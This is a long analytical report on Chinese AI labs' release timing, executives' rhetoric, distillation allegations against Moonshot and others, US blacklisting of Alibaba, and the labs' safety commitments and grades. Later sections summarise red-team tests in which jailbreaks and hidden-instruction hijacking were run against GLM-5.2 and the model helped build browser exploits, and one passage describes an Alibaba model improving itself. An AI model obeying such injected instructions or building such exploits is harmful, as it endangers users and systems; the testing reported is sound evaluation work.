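Moonshot released K3 early on 17 July, China time. Later that day Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, an annual event he had never before addressed in person. The editors of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, call the release "seemingly coordinated" in their introduction, but none of the five specialists argues that it was. O'Brien (2026) also says, in the Associated Press report *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, that the timing was probably no coincidence, but gives no source.

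Moonshot showed K3 at its stand on the first day of the conference. It seems to have released the model before everything was ready. The weights were due ten days later, the technical report had not appeared, and users could run K3 only at its highest and most expensive setting. Within 48 hours, demand had used up almost all of Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. This suggests that Moonshot was working to a deadline.

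However, any exhibitor at a trade fair might time a release for it, and Huawei used the same conference to show its new computing system. Moonshot held no launch event, and Samm Sacks, a DigiChina contributor from the think tank New America, found its stand rather bare, with free tokens as a prize for following the company on social media. The release also came at an odd hour for a display of national strength. It was the middle of the night in Shanghai but working hours in California, where many of Kimi's most valuable users are. Moonshot probably timed the release for the conference, but there is no public evidence that an official asked it to.

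Xi's speech was much more political than anything Moonshot published. He said that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation", not one country's solo performance, and promised to keep encouraging open source. He also urged countries to oppose overstretching national security in AI, a clear reference to American restrictions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the forum that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. K3 served that purpose well, whatever Yang's reasons for publishing it.

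Xi's speech also contained his first known reference to a loss of control (失控) over AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, but she doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. The Party often uses "control" to include political control and a preference for domestic technology. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

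Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change to China's technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, she says, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, but now that the models are close to the frontier, officials want to show foreign governments that they take it seriously. If Lu is right, catching up has made Beijing talk about safety more, whereas a simple account of a race would predict less. She leaves open whether action will follow, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

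### How Moonshot's executives talk

Yang Zhilin's main theme in 2026 has been scarcity. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a National Business Daily report, says that in several public talks Yang described Moonshot's strategy as getting the most intelligence out of limited resources. He made much the same argument at the AGI-Next summit in January. He presents scarcity as an engineering problem, to be solved with models that learn more from each token, handle longer texts and divide work among many agents.

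At the World Economic Forum in early 2026, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). She added that this had forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency. In the quoted remark, Zhang didn't mention the export controls, which her international business audience would have known about, and she made the compute shortage sound like a useful discipline.

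Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, was the most combative executive. On 21 July he gave Chinese reporters the company's first full reply to its critics. He said that Moonshot wanted to explore the upper limit of intelligence and to arm-wrestle (掰掰手腕) with "those three overseas model companies", and that he hoped K3 had given them a bit of a shock. The rivalry he described was sporting and commercial, and he pointed to Anthropic's first profitable quarter as something to emulate.

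Huang came closest to nationalist framing when he talked about prices. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, more than three times as much as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but well below Fable's $50. Huang said that open models and Chinese models should not carry a "low-price label". That partly fits the definition, because it is partly a claim about China's standing, but he was mainly defending K3's price. Liang took a different view, telling investors that China would win customers by being content with less.

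He considered open and closed models suited to different customers, because some companies want to adapt a model and run it on their own machines, while others would rather pay for a reliable service. He promised that Moonshot would keep publishing its models. The company released K3's weights on 27 July, as promised, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Yang, who did his doctorate in Pittsburgh and named his company after a Pink Floyd album, does not use national terms in these statements. When K3 came out, his former supervisor at Carnegie Mellon, Russ Salakhutdinov, called it "a huge win for the open-source community". But Yang has said little in public, and he has a commercial reason to avoid national terms, whatever he believes. Huang said that the number of paying users abroad had grown by 400 per cent, and the American companies DoorDash and Cursor, which makes a coding tool,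 both use Kimi.

In these remarks, Yang and his colleagues do not describe American success as a danger, ask Beijing to act against American companies, or cite foreign competition as a reason to hurry. They also do not discuss the harm that a freely downloadable model might do. Huang came closest by promising that K3 makes up fewer facts than earlier models.

### Anthropic's evidence

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely do this with their own models, but Moonshot is accused of secretly doing it with a competitor's.

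In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, which it had named first in the announcement.

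Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, it said, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The prompts also looked unlike those of ordinary customers, with thousands of near-identical requests concentrated on a few valuable skills such as coding and the use of software tools. The method is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account.

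None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Investors in MiniMax did not seem worried. Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that its shares rose 5.5 per cent the next morning.

In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By the time Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, the accusations covered all four companies whose leaders this report follows.

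| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |

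By daily average, DeepSeek used Claude more than three times as much as Moonshot did, although its total was smaller. The averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

In the September report, Anthropic also makes the new and more embarrassing charge that Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

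### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The most famous accusation has the least evidence. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable 5 on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that Kratsios did not show that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

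Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). His timeline omits three days in June when customers could use Fable, before Anthropic withdrew it. A lab can also add another model's answers late in training, so it would not need access to Fable from the start.

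Anthropic's September report weakens Kratsios's claim more than Xian's joke does. In it, Anthropic says the campaigns it traced to Chinese labs targeted Opus, the family of models below Fable, and that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class. That case was apparently Zhipu's, since Anthropic writes that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's computer security skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic does not accuse Moonshot of copying Fable in the report.

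Anthropic does say that Moonshot used Claude's reasoning to train its models, and the months its account covers include K3's release. It names three versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it believes benefited, but it doesn't name K3. The day before Kratsios's post, Huang had denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and had credited K3's design. His denial and Anthropic's charge could both be true.

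Moonshot could not have built K3 mainly from Claude's answers, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, they would total 230 billion tokens, a little over 1 per cent of the 20 trillion that Huang used as his example of a training set. But the last stages of training use far less data, and a small number of excellent worked solutions can improve a model a good deal at that point. Anthropic says that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

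李 reports that even Dean Ball, a critic at OpenAI, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Ball objected that open models reduce the profits that pay for frontier research. The evidence that Moonshot broke Anthropic's rules is fairly strong, though it comes from one interested party, but the evidence that K3 owes its success to distillation is weak.

### From broken terms of service to national theft

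In February, Anthropic went much further than alleging fraud by some competitors. It warned that foreign labs could feed what they had copied into military and surveillance systems, and referred to labs "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party". It also argued that Chinese progress did not show that export controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on American models, and copying them on a large scale required advanced chips.

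This argument conveniently supports a policy that Anthropic had long favoured. It also makes the case for the controls hard to refute, because a strong Chinese model can be cited as a reason to tighten them and a weak one as evidence that they work. But Anthropic's separate point about safety applies to labs in any country. A lab that copies Claude's abilities does not copy the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and if the lab publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities.

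American officials mostly argued about property rather than safety. Kratsios described the practice as stealing American technology, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and the Entity List. According to Shen, several AI researchers objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Using fake accounts to obtain those outputs can still break a contract or the law, even if the outputs are not stolen property.

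American companies also use Kimi models to build their own products. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for a model that it released the day before K3, according to Fortune, and Cursor built one of its products on the same Kimi model. Moonshot allowed such use by publishing the model's weights, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all.

Beijing also replied in national terms, insisting in July that China had achieved its progress in AI independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). State media placed the accusation in a longer history of containment. Science and Technology Daily's *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026) calls it a familiar American routine in which officials first complain about stolen intellectual property and then impose sanctions.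 In September the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolise AI.

Much of the support cited in this defence came from Americans. Science and Technology Daily cited Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who had praised Moonshot's work, and a professor at Michigan State University. *三大漏洞* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, cited a letter in which Nvidia and more than a hundred other companies urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Those companies were protecting their own access to cheap, capable software, a different aim from China's.

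Moonshot took little part in the argument. Huang talked about architecture, Xian made a joke, and the company declined to comment on the September report. None of them said that Washington was trying to contain China, though the threat of sanctions gave them an obvious chance to say so.

The September charge, if true, would be awkward for Moonshot's defenders in Beijing. Anthropic says the forwarded requests included internal code and working passwords from major Chinese companies, which an engineer had entered while building a system for a large state-owned firm. The requests also included surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese army. Washington complains that American technology was leaking to China, but in these cases Chinese secrets were going to an American company through a product that customers thought was Chinese. That would explain why China's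 internet regulator was reportedly examining Moonshot and DeepSeek by the end of the month.

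## Alibaba: a global company's language on superintelligence and national technology

Alibaba has foreign shareholders and cloud customers on several continents, so patriotic talk at home could cost it money abroad. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, presents the company's plans in Chinese at its conference in Hangzhou. Joe Tsai, the chairman, does much of the talking to foreigners.

### Eddie Wu's three stages, September 2025

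At Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara conference on 24 September 2025, Wu devoted his speech to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans and keeps improving itself. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, Afra considers this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Chinese executives had mostly avoided grand visions since Jack Ma's fall from favour in 2020, and Wu rarely spoke in public.

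Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and that it was only a beginning. He divided the road to ASI into three stages. In the first, models learn from what people have written. In the second, where Wu placed the industry, they assist humans by using tools, writing code and carrying out long tasks.

Wu thought AI would need two advances to reach the third stage, in which it surpasses humans. First, it would need raw data from the physical world instead of the second-hand summaries it mostly gets now. A carmaker's chief executive, for example, plans next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings, and Wu thought an ASI with all the underlying data could design a far better car. Second, AI would have to learn by itself, preparing its own data, retraining itself and upgrading its own design. Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie later described much the same final step.

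Wu also said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) it had announced in February 2025 for AI infrastructure over three years. According to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025), he predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world. If Alibaba believes this, it has a strong commercial reason to hurry, which would apply equally if all its competitors were Chinese.

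Wu said superintelligence would benefit humanity by curing diseases, finding new sources of energy, helping with climate change and perhaps taking people to the stars. His argument does not depend on which country develops it first. The English text that ChinaTalk published does not mention China, but it omits the car example and the forecast about cloud platforms, so Wu may have mentioned the country elsewhere in the speech.

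Others framed the speech in national terms. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025), a report on the speech on the Chinese technology site of Global Times, has "self-developed" technology and "global competition" in its headline. ChinaTalk's introduction to Afra's essay suggests a more ordinary motive. It says Wu sounded sincere, but notes that Alibaba's shares had jumped and that investors everywhere were rewarding companies for spending on AI.

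Afra thinks the speech sounds much like Silicon Valley. Wu borrowed American lab leaders' optimism about superintelligence, but not their warnings about a rival country.

In November he again presented a three-stage account at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a government-backed event. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that he tied the vision to the huge computing power it would require, which Alibaba Cloud sells.

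### What had changed by September 2026

At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu estimated that machines now do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as humans. He predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much as humans, an increase of more than 30,000-fold. The forecast is hard to test because thinking has no agreed unit and the published accounts give no date for reaching that level. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, on the technology site DoNews, treats it as roughly an estimate of how far the AI market can grow.

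Superintelligence was still Wu's goal, but he now discussed it as an engineering project. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) reports him saying the technical path was becoming clearer. Alibaba was already training Qwen 4 and planned later models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The company also said it had begun the self-improvement that Wu had reserved for the third stage a year earlier. In its English press release, Alibaba (2026) describes a month of fully automated work in which Qwen3.8-Max designed experiments, checked data, diagnosed its own errors and completed 33 rounds of improvement. The model's score on Artificial Analysis' general index rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba also credits other training techniques, so the gain cannot be attributed to self-improvement alone.

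Who supervises such a system therefore matters more, but Wu does not address this in the 2025 text, and neither 澎湃新闻 nor Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports him addressing it in 2026. He ended by saying that the more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become, and his plan has no obvious stopping point if he is wrong about that.

The spending plans grew too. Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). That was half the pledge in slightly less than half the time, so the company was on schedule. Wu's new target was for Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Goldman Sachs put the current figure at 5 to 6 gigawatts and expected Alibaba to add 1 or 2 a year, at an annual cost of 200 billion to 300 billion yuan. Reaching 20 gigawatts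 in six years would take about 2.4 a year, so either Alibaba must speed up later or the target is somewhat ambitious.

Wu admitted that Alibaba could not add computing power fast enough to meet demand. He blamed a worldwide shortage of data-centre supplies and, in these accounts, did not mention American export controls. His explanation is true but incomplete, and it offends neither the Chinese nor the American government. Lin Junyang had been blunter in January, when he put China's chance of taking the lead at 20 per cent and named compute as the main reason.

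### Joe Tsai's argument about adoption

In public talks in autumn 2025, Tsai argued that the country that puts AI to use fastest will win the AI race. Americans, he said, wrongly judge the race by who has the strongest language model. Cheap open models help speed adoption because any company can download one, adapt it and run it without asking permission. He also pointed to China's cheaper electricity and large supply of engineers.

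The argument is strongest when it rests on the history of electricity, which Wu used in his 2026 speech. When Edison built his Pearl Street power station in 1882, people used electricity mainly to replace oil lamps and candles. Washing machines and air conditioners came later, after others had built the power stations and grids. If AI develops the same way, most of the gains will go to the factories, hospitals and shops that reorganise their work around it, and a country that uses a slightly weaker model in every factory will do better than a country that uses a brilliant model in a few laboratories.

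Openness could also make a lead at the frontier less profitable, if the best model becomes one component among many and its price keeps falling. At an Alibaba Cloud forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Mark Collier, who runs the PyTorch Foundation, an organisation for open-source AI software, said that the model was no longer the only core of an AI system. He expected companies to use several models at once and to customise open ones. According to 赵's *阿里云WAIC论坛*, he also said that improvements to DeepSeek's software had cut the cost per token by 60 per cent in six months.

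An obvious objection is that the argument suits a company short of advanced chips. Alibaba cannot easily win a contest to train the largest model, so it benefits if people judge the contest by something else. It also rents out computing power, so it earns more when customers use more AI, even if they use a competitor's model. Tsai has been fairly open about the shortage, and has said that it forced Chinese engineers to get more out of the systems they had.

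A convenient argument can still be right, and whether this one is depends largely on whether an open model can stay close to the best closed one. A bank that saves 80 per cent by using a slightly worse model has made a sensible choice, but the saving matters less if the best model can do work that the cheap one cannot do at all. Tang Jie warned in January that the gap might be widening. Self-improving models would make the problem worse, because the lab with the best model could use it to build the next one and increase its lead.

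Alibaba acts as though having the best model matters. It plans models of up to 10 trillion parameters and aims for superintelligence. It also did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, although Wu called Qwen the "Android of the AI era" at the same conference. 浙江日报's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用* (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen's open models and over 300,000 models derived from them. Those figures show wide interest, but downloads do not show whether businesses are using the models.

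Tsai seems to want Alibaba to succeed however the argument is resolved. In Paris in June 2026, he said the company was investing across the whole AI industry rather than betting on one part of it, according to *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. At Apsara that September, he spoke of "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation".

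Tsai's talk of adoption is also close to Beijing's position, and much closer than Wu's talk of superintelligence. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan, whom Afra quotes, observes that China's 2025 "AI+" plan concentrates on what present-day AI can do for the Party's economic and social goals and does not treat AGI as its driving force.

Tsai accepts that China and the United States are in a race, but he doesn't describe American success as a danger. He defines the race by AI adoption, which many countries can achieve at once, so a race of this kind gives a lab little reason to skip safety tests to finish first.

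### The White House memo and the Pentagon list

American officials, by contrast, have described Alibaba as a danger. On 14 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused the company of helping the Chinese military target the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the army access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and passed on knowledge of unfixed software flaws. The memo drew on declassified intelligence, but the newspaper could not verify the allegations.

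Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense" and blamed a rogue voice who wanted to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. The reply was shrewd for an American audience because it put Alibaba on the president's side against an unnamed official in his own government.

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies". Congress requires the list, known as 1260H after a section of a defence law, and it now covers 188 organisations. According to *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, the Pentagon said Alibaba contributed to China's defence industry because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That reason is much narrower than the memo's allegations, so the listing does not confirm that Alibaba helped anyone attack American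 targets.

Chinese technology companies find it hard to avoid dealing with that ministry, and the dealings have not always been friendly. Reuters reported in December 2021 that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. Alibaba's engineers had told Log4j's American maintainers first. This suggests that, at least in 2021, Alibaba was slower to help the Chinese state with software flaws than the memo implies, though the suspension gave it good reason to be quicker the next time.

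The 1260H list is milder than the Entity List, which includes Zhipu. It bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies and, from 2027, from buying their products through third parties, but it does not forbid American firms to sell Alibaba their technology. In Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026), Morningstar analyst Chelsey Tam said that Alibaba does very little business in the United States. She thought the greater risk was that the label would deter American institutional investors and corporate partners.

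Alibaba sued the Pentagon over its China military blacklist on 23 June in a federal court in San Jose. It argued that the Pentagon had produced no substantial evidence and had violated the company's rights to due process and free speech (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). The free-speech claim became more pressing a week later, when a new law barred the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represented a blacklisted firm. All of Alibaba's lobbyists then dropped the company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026).

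The judge suspended the lobbying ban for Alibaba in July and granted a preliminary injunction against the ban on 26 October. Alibaba remains on the list while she considers separately whether to remove it. The company has some reason for hope, because the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec won an injunction in August that blocked its own listing, as Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

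Alibaba asked an American judge to protect it under the American constitution. The day before the lawsuit, Beijing retaliated by restricting exports to ten American entities and government purchases from 46 American companies, but Alibaba did not publicly call for such measures against American companies.

### The same message in English and Chinese

On 24 June Alibaba gave the state-run Global Times a statement on the lawsuit. The English version in Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) denies that Alibaba is a military company or part of any "military-civil fusion strategy", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. It also calls the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious", a term in American administrative law for decisions that a court can overturn.

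The Chinese version, which the news portal iFeng relayed in October, makes essentially the same case. It contains the same two denials, but says that the decision "lacks a factual basis" (缺乏事实依据). It omits the legal term, presumably because the term means little to a Chinese reader, and adds no patriotic language in its place. iFeng was summarising an earlier report, so the company's exact words may have differed.

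In English, Alibaba also appealed to American self-interest, calling itself "the principal gateway to the Chinese market" for many American businesses. The angrier language in the Global Times article comes from Chinese academics and trade experts, one of whom called the blacklist a farce. A reader skimming the article could easily attribute their views to Alibaba.

The difference is larger in how the company described its new chip, the Zhenwu V900. Speaking to a Chinese audience in Hangzhou, Wu called it "China's most powerful domestically developed AI chip", according to Yicai Global. Alibaba's English press release of the same day introduces it as the latest processor from T-Head, the company's chip-design subsidiary, and calls Alibaba's new chips "proprietary", but does not say that the V900 is China's most powerful.

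Wu's claim is only partly nationalist, because he was ranking the V900 against other Chinese chips, above all Huawei's, and many Chinese customers have to look for a domestic supplier. 浙江日报, a provincial Party newspaper, went further, saying that "independent and controllable" (自主可控) computing infrastructure was supporting industries across the country. Xi Jinping had used the same phrase at the Politburo's study session on AI. The newspaper does not attribute the phrase to Wu, though he may well be glad of such coverage.

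### Alibaba's chips and Nvidia's

Alibaba develops Chinese chips as well as talking about them. Its subsidiary T-Head, founded in 2018, had shipped 560,000 AI chips by April 2026, according to 叶. Huawei sold about 200,000 in 2024 alone. T-Head's total covers several years and probably several kinds of chip, so it gives little indication of how many could train a large model. An Alibaba Cloud employee told 叶 that the company was building large servers from Zhenwu chips as fast as the chips arrived, because demand exceeded supply.

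The V900 has more memory than Nvidia's H200 (216 gigabytes against 141) and exchanges data with other chips faster (1,200 gigabytes a second against 900), but those figures do not measure how fast a chip calculates. Alibaba will not begin mass production until early 2027, about three years after the H200 went on sale. Nvidia has already released much better chips than the H200.

T-Head also gives Alibaba a chip team under the same owner as its model team, which the start-ups lack. In January Lin regretted that the two teams had not worked together more closely. By September, Qwen3.8-Max had run for more than 60 hours to improve the design of a bus module, which moves data around a chip, and Alibaba reported a 42 per cent cut in area.

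Alibaba still wanted Nvidia's chips. Days after Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba and ByteDance were keen to place large orders if Beijing agreed. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases that might hurt domestic chipmakers, so the companies needed Beijing's consent. In late January 2026 Reuters reported, again citing unnamed sources, that China had given Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent permission to buy H200s, on conditions that officials were still settling.

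The permission shows what Alibaba wanted, but not how many chips it received. What the company buys doesn't reliably show what its leaders believe, because the US government can block Nvidia's sales and the Chinese government can block Alibaba's purchases. If Alibaba ends up with mostly Chinese chips, the reason may be conviction, price or a lack of alternatives.

Chinese companies can avoid part of the problem by using data centres abroad. In its 2025 introduction to Afra's essay, ChinaTalk said that Alibaba and ByteDance were spending mainly to gain access to Nvidia chips outside China, because Huawei could not make enough of its own. Wu's target of 20 gigawatts is for data centres worldwide, and he did not say what share would be in China or whose chips they would use.

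Alibaba's purchasing therefore matches a modest version of self-reliance, in which a company develops its own chips so that no foreign government can cut it off completely. It does not match a policy of doing without foreign technology. Wu has not promised such a policy in either speech, and it would be expensive for a cloud company with customers waiting.

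## Safety commitments and test results of the four Chinese companies

Of the four companies, Zhipu has made the firmest safety promise to anyone outside China. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments arranged. It was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

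Under the Seoul pledge, a signatory has to decide in advance how much risk of severe harm it would find intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below that threshold, and refrain from developing or deploying a model if it can't. It also had to publish these rules as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, Zhipu still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they had not promised one in Seoul.

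In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association with official backing, issued its own safety commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. The commitments don't require companies to set risk thresholds or publish a framework, so a company can honour them without telling outsiders what would make it withhold a model.

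Openness is the easiest of these promises to check, and the companies have done little to keep it. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including all four companies, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch day. Nine is very few, even though the count makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are by including models older than the pledge and probably many minor variants, which Alibaba in particular publishes in large numbers. The companies may also have tested other models privately.

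Zhipu may be starting to behave differently. In August 2026, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, along with the interpretability research that Tang Jie had promised in July. A staged release, which gives some users a model before everyone else, is a form of restraint, and an unusual one for a company that gives its models away. But Zhipu has not published a threshold for stopping a release, so outsiders can't tell what findings would have stopped this one.

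### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies, chosen largely by their position on a leaderboard in April. Moonshot was not among them. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then each graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero.

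| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
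| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Chinese companies do best on current harms, which covers how models behave in safety benchmarks and matters such as privacy, watermarking and military use. Zhipu and Alibaba both beat Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in this category. All three Chinese companies fail risk assessment, which covers whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as mounting cyberattacks or copying themselves, and lets outsiders check the results. Their models behave tolerably in outside tests, but the companies publish little evidence that they have looked for the worst dangers themselves.

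Since the previous edition in winter 2025, Zhipu has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba has stayed at D-. The three failing companies come from three continents, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem.

The institute admits the main weakness of its method, which is that it relies mostly on public information and so has trouble distinguishing a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. Chinese companies disclose very little. Companies also score higher on a few indicators if they agree with the institute or take part in Western schemes. One indicator covers reporting to the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. Others cover whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree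 that it is safe. But all of these are in the information-sharing category, so they can't explain failing grades in other categories. The questionnaire doesn't seem to have mattered much, since Zhipu returned it and Alibaba did not, and Zhipu finished only a hundredth of a point ahead.

The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation because a Chinese executive might reasonably object that obeying binding law should count for more than publishing a voluntary policy. The experts still called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The American leaders have published frameworks, but the experts found those weak too, and no company scored above D+ on existential safety.

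### American government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government has tested several Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also put Zhipu on the Entity List, so it has a national stake in what it finds, and its reports sometimes reflect this. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it reported that they lagged behind American ones in performance, security, cost and adoption, although low adoption does not make a model unsafe.

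Its later reports contain enough detail to judge the methods. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded Zhipu's model and ran it on their own servers. They gave it 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. But it refused none of ten long tasks that involved building working attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser. Its safeguards seem to respond much more to a user's stated bad intentions than to work that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

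The other results were mixed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. It did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI's software also designed attacks for the model, which resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Zhipu had published no results of its own on any of this when it released the model.

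CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. But on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The second test is the better guide because no developer can have trained on it, but outsiders can't check it.

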